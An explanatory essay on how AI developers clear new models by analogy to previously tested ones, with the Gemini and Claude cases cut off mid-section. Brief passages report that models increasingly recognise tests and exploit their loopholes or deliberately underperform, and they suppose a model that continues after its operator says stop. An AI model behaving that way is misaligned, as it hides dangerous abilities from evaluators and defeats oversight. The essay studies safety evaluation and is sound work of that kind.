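# Judging a New AI Model's Safety by Its Resemblance to Earlier Models

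## What it means to judge a new model by an earlier one

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some governments and independent groups also run tests. Nobody repeats every test on every model. Testers often compare a new model with one they have already assessed and apply the older result to both. Google, for example, cleared Gemini 3.5 Flash based on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model already assessed is the *reference model*. A safety finding about it that people apply to the new model without repeating the test is a *carried-over result*.

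Judging a new model by an earlier one is what philosophers call an argument from analogy. The earlier model has some features, F, and gave some result, R, when people tested it. The new model shares F, so it will probably give R as well. On the usual reading, the conclusion of such an argument can be false even when its premises are true. The strength of the argument depends mostly on which features F includes. In practice, many of the problems arise because people tend to leave F vague ("it's basically the last model, only cheaper").

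### What testers measure

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. Testers might ask it questions about laboratory work that normally take a trained virologist to answer, or put it on a practice computer network to see whether it can break into other machines. In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm, for instance by talking it out of a refusal. The developer then publishes a *system card* (Google calls it a "model card"), which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

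A score leads to a decision only if someone has set a threshold for it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger security and controls on use. A developer can also set a somewhat lower *alert threshold*, which triggers closer testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It also reports that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. When companies add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, a finding of "safe" carried over from an earlier model can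 determine whether the new model gets them.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of what a system "can do" from the philosophical literature. A system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Having the ability is called competence, and showing it on a given occasion is called performance. Testers see only performance, so they try to bring it closer to competence through *elicitation*, which can mean writing better instructions, giving the model tools, allowing it many attempts or training it a little further on the task. If they put little effort into elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

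Safety testing takes time and money. Automated question sets are cheap to rerun, but the tests most informative about real harm are usually expensive. To find out whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit beginners, give the model to only some of them, and observe both groups in the lab. Few people have the expertise to judge the results. Meanwhile, developers release new models and revisions every few months, sometimes more often. If a trial takes six months and a developer releases a model every three, two newer models will be out by the time the results are in.

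Some comparison with earlier models is hard to avoid, and developers' own rules allow for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's policy under which the company should also consider outside findings about "our models (or similar models)" in its final assessment. Using these findings to supplement the company's own work seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which models are similar.

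### Which likenesses count

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that calling two things "similar" means almost nothing unless the speaker says in what respect. Any two things share endlessly many properties and differ in endlessly many others. Two AI models, for example, both run on electricity. Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) calls "is similar to" "little more than a blank to be filled".

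Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took Goodman's objection seriously but still defended similarity. They argued that the process of comparing two things determines the respects in which they are compared, and does so in regular ways that psychologists can study. In one experiment they cite, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more alike when the topic was pets than when no topic was given. This answers Goodman for psychology, but it leaves a problem for safety work, because two honest people with different purposes can disagree about how alike the same two models are. The obvious remedy is to name the hazard before comparing them, since a new model may be nearly interchangeable with the reference model as a writing assistant but a poor match for it as a tool for breaking into computers.

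Naming the hazard doesn't settle which shared features are relevant to it. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on analogy in the 1960s, used a division that goes back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The *positive analogy* is what two things share, the *negative analogy* is how they differ, and the *neutral analogy* is what nobody has checked yet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* illustrates this with a wooden scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel. The ratio of wing length to tail length is the same in the model and the real aircraft, so it is part of the positive analogy. The wood is part of the negative analogy, because the real aircraft is made of other materials. Engineers use the known similarities to learn about the neutral analogy.

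For two AI models, the positive analogy (what they share) might include the developer, the training method and the scores on general tests, and the negative analogy (how they differ) might include a newer batch of training data. The new model's hazard score belongs to the neutral analogy, because nobody would need the argument if the score were already known. Neutral features may turn out to be shared or different. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, for example, worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

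According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Hesse required observable similarities, a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in any essential property. The causal requirement is partly right but probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points also attracted the laboratory fluid, so Franklin predicted that they would attract lightning too, though he knew of no mechanism linking the twelve properties to this one. Much reasoning about AI models is similar. General scores and hazard scores tend to rise together, and people infer one from the other without knowing quite why they are related.

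Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the useful part of Hesse's requirement. Bartha requires a clear connection between the shared features and the result in the case already understood. This can be a causal link, a functional relationship or a mathematical proof. There must also be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case. Suppose a reference model did badly on a virology test because it could not work out why an experiment had failed. The comparison then depends on whether the new model can troubleshoot experiments, not on its price tier or version number. Troubleshooting skill is a *risk-relevant feature*, a property that helps to cause or prevent the harm. Price tier is a *surface feature*, which is easy to see but has no effect on the harm.

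Many resemblances don't necessarily add up to a good argument, because some count against the conclusion. John Stuart Mill held instead that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold is bad for life, so the closer match makes the weaker case. Something similar can happen with two AI models that both know a lot of chemistry. If the reference model was harmless *despite* its knowledge of chemistry, because its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, then the shared knowledge is no reason to expect the new model to be harmless.

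Dedre Gentner, one of the psychologists who replied to Goodman, has studied the difference between surface and structural likeness for decades. Surface likeness is a match between properties, while structural likeness is a match between relations, above all causal ones. An atom is structurally like the solar system because electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun. The sun's color is irrelevant to the comparison. Gentner and Markman, in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (1997), call a match on properties alone a "mere-appearance" match and consider it of very limited use for prediction.

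People can usually tell surface similarity from structural similarity when both cases are in front of them, but they are worse at finding a relevant case to compare. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) reports an experiment in which people read a large set of stories and later saw new ones, some with the same causal plot as an old story and some with only similar characters and events. Readers judged that inferences from one story would hold better for the other when the two shared a plot. But when they were asked which old stories came to mind, they mostly wrote down the ones that were similar on the surface. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a later experiment in which participants had to argue a case by analogy with well-known films. 70% of them used the relevant film when the case resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the resemblance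 was only structural.

These experiments apply only loosely to a safety team, which picks its reference model from a list, usually a short one, rather than from memory. Still, the model at the top of that list is likely to be the one with the previous version number. Often that will be a fine choice, because successive versions from one developer tend to share much of their training, and Gentner points out that surface and structural likeness usually go together in ordinary life. Experts also get better at recalling structural matches, though experiments on physicians, who often base a diagnosis on a similar past patient, show more directly how much that helps.

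Another difference is that scientists often treat a likeness as a reason to run a test, whereas anyone relying on a carried-over result treats it as a reason to skip one. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed this. Franklin likewise ended the list about lightning with "Let the experiment be made." Skipping a test takes a much stronger argument, because the conclusion has to be probable rather than just worth investigating, and very probable where the possible harm is severe.

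### Three inferences that are easy to confuse

People who compare AI models draw at least three different conclusions, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

The boldest claim is that the new model is the "same as the earlier model", meaning that it will give about the same results and every finding about the earlier model carries over. This assumes that nothing relevant to risk has changed, which is plausible for a small repair to an existing model but much less so for a newly trained one.

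A second inference starts from the weaker claim that the new model is "no more capable than the earlier model." If the reference model was too weak to be dangerous, and the new one is no stronger, then the new one is too weak as well. Let *g* be general ability and *h* the score on some hazard. The inference goes from *g*(new) ≤ *g*(reference) to *h*(new) ≤ *h*(reference). This is safe only if *h* never falls as *g* rises and the relation between the two is the same in both models. The conclusion is easier to support than that of the first inference because it only puts an upper limit on the hazard. But it doesn't help when the reference model was itself over the threshold, or when the new model is plainly more capable.

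When a new model is more capable than earlier ones, people treat it as the "next point on the trend". They take several reference models, see how fast the hazard score has been rising, and extend the line. This assumes that whatever caused the earlier rises is still raising the score at about the same pace.

A made-up example shows how the three can differ. A developer has released two models, first Alder and then Birch, and is about to release Cedar. Each hazard has a capability threshold of 40 and an alert threshold of 35. The developer knows all the figures for Alder and Birch, but only the general score for Cedar. The last two figures in Cedar's row are the results it would get in a full test.

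| Model | General ability | Biology hazard | Cyber hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (oldest) | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Birch | 60 | 30 | 28 |
| Cedar (new) | 58 | 22 | 45 |

Cedar's general score is two points below Birch's, so the developer reasons that Cedar is no more capable than Birch. This reasoning works for biology, where the ceiling is 30 and Cedar would score 22. It fails badly for cyber, where the ceiling is 28 but Cedar would score 45, which is over the capability threshold. The alert threshold gives no protection because nobody runs the test that would show Cedar had crossed it.

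Predicting "same as Birch" works no better, giving figures of 30 and 28. The first is wrong but leads to the right decision, and the second leads to a dangerous model being cleared.

Extending the trend gives the opposite result. The cyber score rose by 18 points from Alder to Birch, so Cedar's projected score is 46, which is almost exactly right. The biology score rose by 10, which puts Cedar at 40, on the threshold, so the developer would prepare safeguards against a hazard that Cedar doesn't pose.

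Training could explain the difference. Suppose the developer gave each new model much more practice at writing and repairing code, but the general test contains hardly any code. Practice with code is then the risk-relevant feature for cyberattack, and the general score does not measure it. Suppose also that the developer removed most biology papers from Cedar's training data, which broke the biology trend. The ceiling on biology then held partly by luck, because the developer relied on the general score and did not consider the missing papers.

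The trend inference's success on cyber makes its weakness easy to miss. Two points always lie on a line, so the fit is no evidence of a trend. Someone also has to choose the horizontal axis, just as someone has to fill in Goodman's blank, and the prediction depends on that choice. For Cedar, the same two points give a predicted cyber score of 46 when plotted against release order, but about 24 when plotted against general ability.

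Real models are uneven enough to make such cases a concern. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they do well on some hard tasks but fail at others that look simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture. A single general score averages out these differences. Regulators who sort models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, face the same difficulty. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Compute is easy to count, but according to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of recent improvement comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these, letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, adds ability without any extra training.

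### Behaviour and safeguards

So far, the hazard has been a matter of capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes *propensity* as what a system "tends" to do, and capability as what it can do. A model may be able to deceive its user but hardly ever do so. The claim that a new model is "no more capable" than an earlier one therefore doesn't cover its propensities.

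*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard formula for ability tests, in which the chance of success on a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Under this formula, more ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when the model's propensity θ lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*.

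Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays best on average, at $15, but a reckless model chooses the chance of $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. If a new model has no more of an ability than the reference model, that limits what it can do. But if it has no more of a propensity, it may have fallen below the acceptable range. For example, a model that defers too little may carry on after its operator has told it to stop, although one that defers too readily will help whoever asks.

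Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their method on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other of a trait. Propensities they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. Models with similar abilities behaved differently when their propensities differed, which is fairly direct evidence against inferring behaviour from capability. The study covered four traits, though, and they are very different from deception or sabotage: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about.

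*Safeguards* are measures a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model's abilities, such as training it to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, and checking who may have an account. They can change while the ability stays the same. If red-teamers failed for weeks to get past the reference model's refusals, that result applies only to the refusals and filters they tested. The developer had to train a new model to refuse all over again, and a product that runs the reference model without the filter lacks part of what the red-teamers tested.

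Finally, R itself can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If the reference model underperformed for that reason, or because its testers put little work into elicitation, its score is too low. Every model that a developer clears by comparison with it inherits the error, even if the two models match perfectly.

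## Gemini 3.5 Flash: cleared on the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Google calls its faster, cheaper models "Flash" and the ones it recommends for harder tasks "Pro". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), briefly argues that the new model is unlikely to pose a severe risk. Google had already tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and found it below every capability threshold. It judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities or material gains over 3.1 Pro "with respect to Frontier Safety", and concluded that 3.5 Flash was also unlikely to reach any threshold.

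This applies the "no more capable" inference to hazards instead of general ability. Outsiders can check part of it because Google published general scores for both models and, in August, ran full tests on a later model from the same line.

### The safety buffer

Google tests whether its strongest models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or harmful manipulation, and whether they have abilities that could speed up AI research or weaken human control. It calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale.

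Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a rule, based on Google's alert thresholds, called the "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold for a hazard, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the capability threshold.

Let *T* be the capability threshold, *A* the alert threshold, and Δ the most that any new model could raise the hazard score before the next round. If the tested model scores below *A*, later models must score below *A* + Δ, so the rule is safe whenever Δ ≤ *T* − *A*. In the made-up example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, this buffer of *T* − *A* was five points. Birch was below the alert threshold on cyber, so the rule would have cleared Cedar, even though Cedar alone raised the score by 17 points.

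The rule does not require new models to resemble the tested one. It relies on a prediction of how fast ability can rise between tests, and prediction over time has problems of its own. To guard against a wrong prediction, Google also runs tests when it detects a significant jump in capability, and under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing the jump, which again requires comparing new models with earlier ones.

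The April 2026 framework explains how Google makes that comparison. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first general release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. To judge the increase, staff look at the model's provenance, size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the hazard tests, but don't have to.

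Provenance is probably the most useful item on that list after the benchmarks, since two models that come from the same initial training share most of what they learned in it. Size and input types tell you little about whether a model can plan an attack. The second condition leaves a lot to the company's judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the clearer procedure but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside. (Anthropic has its own rule for when a new version is close enough to an old one to skip full tests.)

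### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash

Between November 2025 and August 2026 Google tested three models in this family fully and cleared at least four others by comparison.

| Model | Published | Basis for clearing it | Separate cyber tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Full tests | Part of full tests |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Results for 3 Pro | No |
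| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Full tests | Part of full tests |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Results for 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Full tests | Part of full tests |

The first round shows what a full test involves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes 12 hard cyberattack challenges, each covering one bottleneck in an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The testers gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google also built 13 harder challenges that simulate a whole attack, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. Google therefore placed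 the model above the alert threshold but below the capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed the cyber alert threshold, so the safety buffer had stopped covering cyberattack before the Gemini 3 family. That is why Google ran extra cyber tests on some of the later models.

Even this full round included results carried over from an earlier version. Google ran its complete set of chemical and biological tests on what it calls a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It then did limited extra testing on the final version and found no reason to repeat the other tests. Google also used the earlier version to test for stealth and situational awareness (whether a model can work out and use facts about its own setting).

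A month later, Google DeepMind cleared 3 Flash in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) on the results for 3 Pro because 3 Flash was "less capable". This is the simplest form of the "no more capable" inference, which treats the older model's capability as an upper limit on the newer one's. It works even for cyberattack, where no buffer remained. But the biological finding had now been carried over twice, from the earlier version of 3 Pro to the final one and then to 3 Flash.

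In February Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro fully and found it below the alert thresholds in every area except cyberattack, where it was again between the alert and capability thresholds. By May Google no longer described its new Flash model as less capable than the reference model. It claimed only that 3.5 Flash was not materially more capable in the areas that matter for severe risk, a narrower claim that needs a different kind of evidence.

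Google built 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash, and it built both 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro. 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro therefore share an ancestor, but neither was built on the other. Their model cards give little detail on how far they have diverged. For the training data of 3.5 Flash, Google refers readers to the card for 3 Flash, which refers them to the card for 3 Pro. The data had changed by the time of the next Flash model. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives that model's knowledge cutoff as March 2026, a month after Google published the results for 3.1 Pro, so its training data included material that can't have been used to train its reference model.

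### How the two models compare

Google's May card gives scores for both models on 13 measures. Gemini 3.5 Flash was ahead on ten, one of them by only 0.3 points, and behind on three.

| Test | What it covers | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Coding through a command line | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| MCP Atlas | Multi-step work with outside tools | 83.6% | 78.2% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional knowledge work (Elo rating) | 1656 | 1314 |
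| Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 57.9% | 43.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 72.1% | 77.1% |
| MRCR v2 | Recall from long texts (128,000 tokens) | 77.3% | 84.9% |

Some of these gaps are large. A lead of 342 points on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 88% of head-to-head comparisons. Others are less certain. For Terminal-bench, Google DeepMind (2026) ran the test itself on the Flash models but took 3.1 Pro's score from a public leaderboard. Its July card for 3.6 Flash gives 3.1 Pro 73.8% on the same test, which cuts 3.5 Flash's lead from 5.9 points to 2.4.

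Neither model is ahead on everything, so the general scores can't establish that 3.5 Flash is no more dangerous than 3.1 Pro. Roughly, 3.5 Flash was better at long tasks with tools, and 3.1 Pro was better at academic questions and abstract reasoning. Of these strengths, academic knowledge seems more relevant to chemical and biological weapons, although planning also matters there. Coding and tool use are clearly relevant to cyberattacks, and 3.5 Flash led on both. The comparison is therefore weakest for cyberattacks, but Google ran extra tests in that area, so its practice was more sensible than the card's general argument suggests.

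Google published very little of the evidence, though. According to the card, 3.5 Flash had no material increase in performance on the severe hazards and was below the cyber capability threshold in additional testing. The card includes no hazard score for either claim and does not name the cyber tests. In July, Google DeepMind's web page of full safety reports still had only the one for Gemini 3 Pro, although the February card summarises the results for 3.1 Pro hazard by hazard.

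Some of the missing numbers would have been easy to produce. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used multiple-choice tests on laboratory biology, including one on troubleshooting complex virology protocols. Running such a test on 3.5 Flash and publishing its score beside 3.1 Pro's would have compared the two models on something close to the hazard. The result would not have proved much by itself, since Google treats these tests as high-level signals.

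One relevant figure did appear two months later, in an announcement of a different product. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, report a search for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the same number of runs, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 separate confirmed issues and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. So 3.5 Flash was good at one step of a cyberattack, but completing an attack takes much more than finding a flaw. Popa and Flynn give no figure for 3.1 Pro.

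Google cleared two other models on the results for 3.1 Pro, and they make its wording look less informative. It used almost the same sentence for both: the model "excels at agents and coding" but shows no material increase in the severe-risk areas. Yet the two compare very differently with 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) is the card for a small model for high-volume work such as translation. It includes nine results that Google also gave for 3.1 Pro in July. Flash-Lite was behind on seven, level on one and ahead on one, so it is fairly safe to treat 3.1 Pro as a ceiling. Gemini 3.6 Flash was ahead of 3.1 Pro on all ten results compared. On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, it scored 49% to 3.1 Pro's 12%.

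The model card for 3.6 Flash reports extra testing only for cyber, but the model also outscored 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, by 63.9% to 42.6%. Skill at this work is plainly relevant to one of Google's severe hazards, a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The 21-point lead is a reason to rerun Google's test for that hazard, although that test uses a different benchmark and 3.6 Flash may not have been near the threshold.

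For ordinary content safety, Google compared 3.5 Flash mainly with 3 Flash, using automated tests of whether a model breaks the company's content policies. Human red-teamers compared it with 3.1 Pro on problems outside those policies. Using a different reference model for content safety makes sense, because models of similar ability can behave differently. *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, a forum post by an outside tester, McCallion, reports that 3.5 Flash and a preview of 3.1 Pro went wrong in different ways in longer conversations. The preview did worse in a scenario about a user in crisis, scoring in the lowest tier on all three turns. The post covers only a handful of scenarios, so it is weak evidence about the models in general, but it is a reason not to assume that all Gemini 3 models behave alike.

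### What the August tests found

Google then fully tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, two versions after 3.5 Flash, under the April framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no capability threshold. Expert red-teamers got modestly more help from the model than from the web, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google still placed the model below the capability threshold because the average red-teaming scores were modest and an expert had to steer the model to get certain details.

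This doesn't prove that Google was wrong about 3.5 Flash in May, because the model and the framework had both changed since then, and the tests may have too. Version 3.7 beat 3.6 on every test in the card except chart reading, and 3.6 had improved on 3.5. A change of framework alone can also move a model across an alert threshold. Google DeepMind explained in November 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons under the older rules, but that the newer Gemini 3 Pro fell below it after Google recalibrated the threshold to real-world harm.

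Google's claim in May also concerned the *capability* threshold, so it could have been true even if 3.5 Flash was over the alert threshold. The August result gives the claim some support, because the ceiling argument also applies to earlier models. If 3.7 Flash is below the capability threshold and 3.5 Flash was no better at the dangerous tasks, then 3.5 Flash was below it too. This inference would fail if 3.7 Flash had lost some ability that 3.5 Flash had, or if stronger safeguards had lowered 3.7 Flash's red-teaming score. Google did strengthen its safeguards in these areas over the summer.

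The safety buffer also seems to have worked as intended this time. Chemical and biological ability was below the alert threshold in February, and in August a full test found it between the alert and capability thresholds. How close it came to the capability threshold is unknown, because Google publishes neither threshold as a number. In April Google added a "tracked" level for chemical and biological weapons, meant for significant but less than severe harm. Puzzlingly, 3.7 Flash was below that level but over the alert threshold for *severe* harm. The GovAI post had already criticized the framework for not explaining how significant and severe harm differ in practice.

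Running the August tests on both 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro would settle most of this. If 3.5 Flash scored well above 3.1 Pro in biology, that would mean the comparison in May was wrong, though the decision to release the model may still have been right. If the two scored about the same, Google's judgement would look much better than the evidence it published.

Between the full tests in February and August, Google released at least three models based on 3.1 Pro's results. If one of them had crossed an alert threshold outside cyber, Google might not have found out until August. Releases have since come even closer together. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash launched on 2 September, three weeks after the company's previous language model. Google returned to a full assessment for its next generation.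 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, contains a separate assessment for each hazard and a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

### How well general ability predicts a hazard

Google's framework lets general benchmarks help decide whether a new version needs hazard tests, though Google did not claim to infer hazard scores from general scores alone. Using them this way is reasonable only if general and hazard scores are correlated. Researchers usually study this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If that sum accounts for nearly all of the variation, a single "general factor" is enough to describe a model's scores.

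In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this to dozens of openly available models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in the scores, and the first three together about 97%. They interpreted the third component as mostly programming skill. So even among 2024 models, programming, the skill closest to cyberattack, varied partly independently of general ability.

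Ren, Basart and colleagues asked the same question about safety tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). They calculated a general ability score for each model from ordinary benchmarks and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Knowledge useful for making weapons correlated strongly with general ability, which supports using general scores to warn of that hazard. Other measures, such as how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, could correlate much less strongly.

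Both studies used models that are now far out of date. More recently, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combined many benchmarks into one scale by fitting the standard formula for ability tests, with a single ability score for each model. Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can compare models that never took the same tests. But the method assumes a single ability from the start, so the scale can't show that hazards follow that ability. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension, on which models score high if they are good at acting with tools but weak at vision and mathematics. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models. 3.5 Flash differs from 3.1 Pro partly in this way, although 3.5 Flash wasn't weak at vision.

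A factor that explains 80% of the variation in hazard across all models is much less informative when comparing two models that are close together. Suppose a model's hazard score, in standard deviations across all models, is *h* = 0.89*g* + *e*, where *g* is general ability and *e* is everything else. If *g* explains 80% of the variation in *h*, then *e* has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If a new model is one standard deviation below its reference model in general ability, and the two values of *e* are unrelated and normally distributed, the chance that the new model is more hazardous is about 8%. If it is only a fifth of a standard deviation below, which is more typical of neighbours in a product line, the chance is about 39%. Shared training should make the two values of *e* more alike. If they correlate at 0.8, the 39% drops to about 26%, which is still too high to rule out that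 the new model is more hazardous.

In this calculation, distance from the threshold protects the developer. If the second model is still a fifth of a standard deviation below its reference, the values of *e* are again unrelated, and the capability threshold is a full standard deviation above the reference model's hazard score, the new model has only about a 3% chance of reaching the threshold. A rough comparison can therefore be good enough when the reference model is far below a hazard's threshold, but inadequate when it is already close. Cyber was the one hazard for which 3.1 Pro had already passed the alert threshold.

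Recent scores show how much a model's performance on particular tasks can differ from what its overall score suggests. Google DeepMind's August card lists a composite intelligence index on which Claude Sonnet 5 scores 55 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 52. But on bioinformatics problems that human experts find difficult, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 41.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 34.1%. On the easier problems in the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 led with 87.5% to Gemini's 80.6%. These are ordinary research questions, not weapons tests, and the two models come from different companies. Still, using Claude Sonnet 5 as a ceiling for Gemini 3.6 Flash would have underestimated Gemini on the difficult problems.

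Some dangerous capabilities have changed more than others across Google's own models. Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, according to Google DeepMind, the average score on AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times a human baseline, and cyber ability also increased. The largest measured effect on people's beliefs in the manipulation study did not change, and stealth stayed roughly the same. Changes can also differ within biology. When Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with its previous best model, it found a notable gain on questions about cloning but no statistically significant change in virology troubleshooting.

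Developers can also deliberately make a model less dangerous than its general ability would suggest. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The model remained very capable overall: Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), has it leading the models with downloadable weights in December. Its predecessor had scored 33% on the hacking test, so the removal undid only a small part of the progress between versions.

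Suppose a developer uses a filtered model like this as the reference for a successor with the same general ability, and the cyber capability threshold corresponds to a score of 85%. If the successor's training data includes the missing material, it could score near 90%, and the developer would still clear it by comparing general scores. Extra training can have a similar effect. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber by training 3.5 Flash further to find and repair security flaws, and Popa and Flynn report that it found 55 issues in V8, compared with 47 for the ordinary version. It also did significantly better than 3.6 Flash, the newer general model, on a separate set of hard-to-find flaws in browsers and other complex software. Google gives only governments and trusted partners access to the specialised model.

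## Claude: when a new version is close enough to skip full tests

Google relies on judgement to decide whether a later version of a model needs full tests. Anthropic had a numerical rule until February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework and removed the numbers. That autumn it placed two new models below its higher capability thresholds, mainly because they were no more capable than a model it had just tested.

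Anthropic offers Claude in several sizes. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet and Opus. In 2026 Anthropic added a more capable class, which it releases to the public as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos, which has looser safeguards in some fields.

### The "notably more capable" test

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. The new model needed its own comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable". This meant either that its improvement on automated tests in risk-relevant fields was worth a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or that six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training after the initial run) and better elicitation had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless a senior official ordered it.

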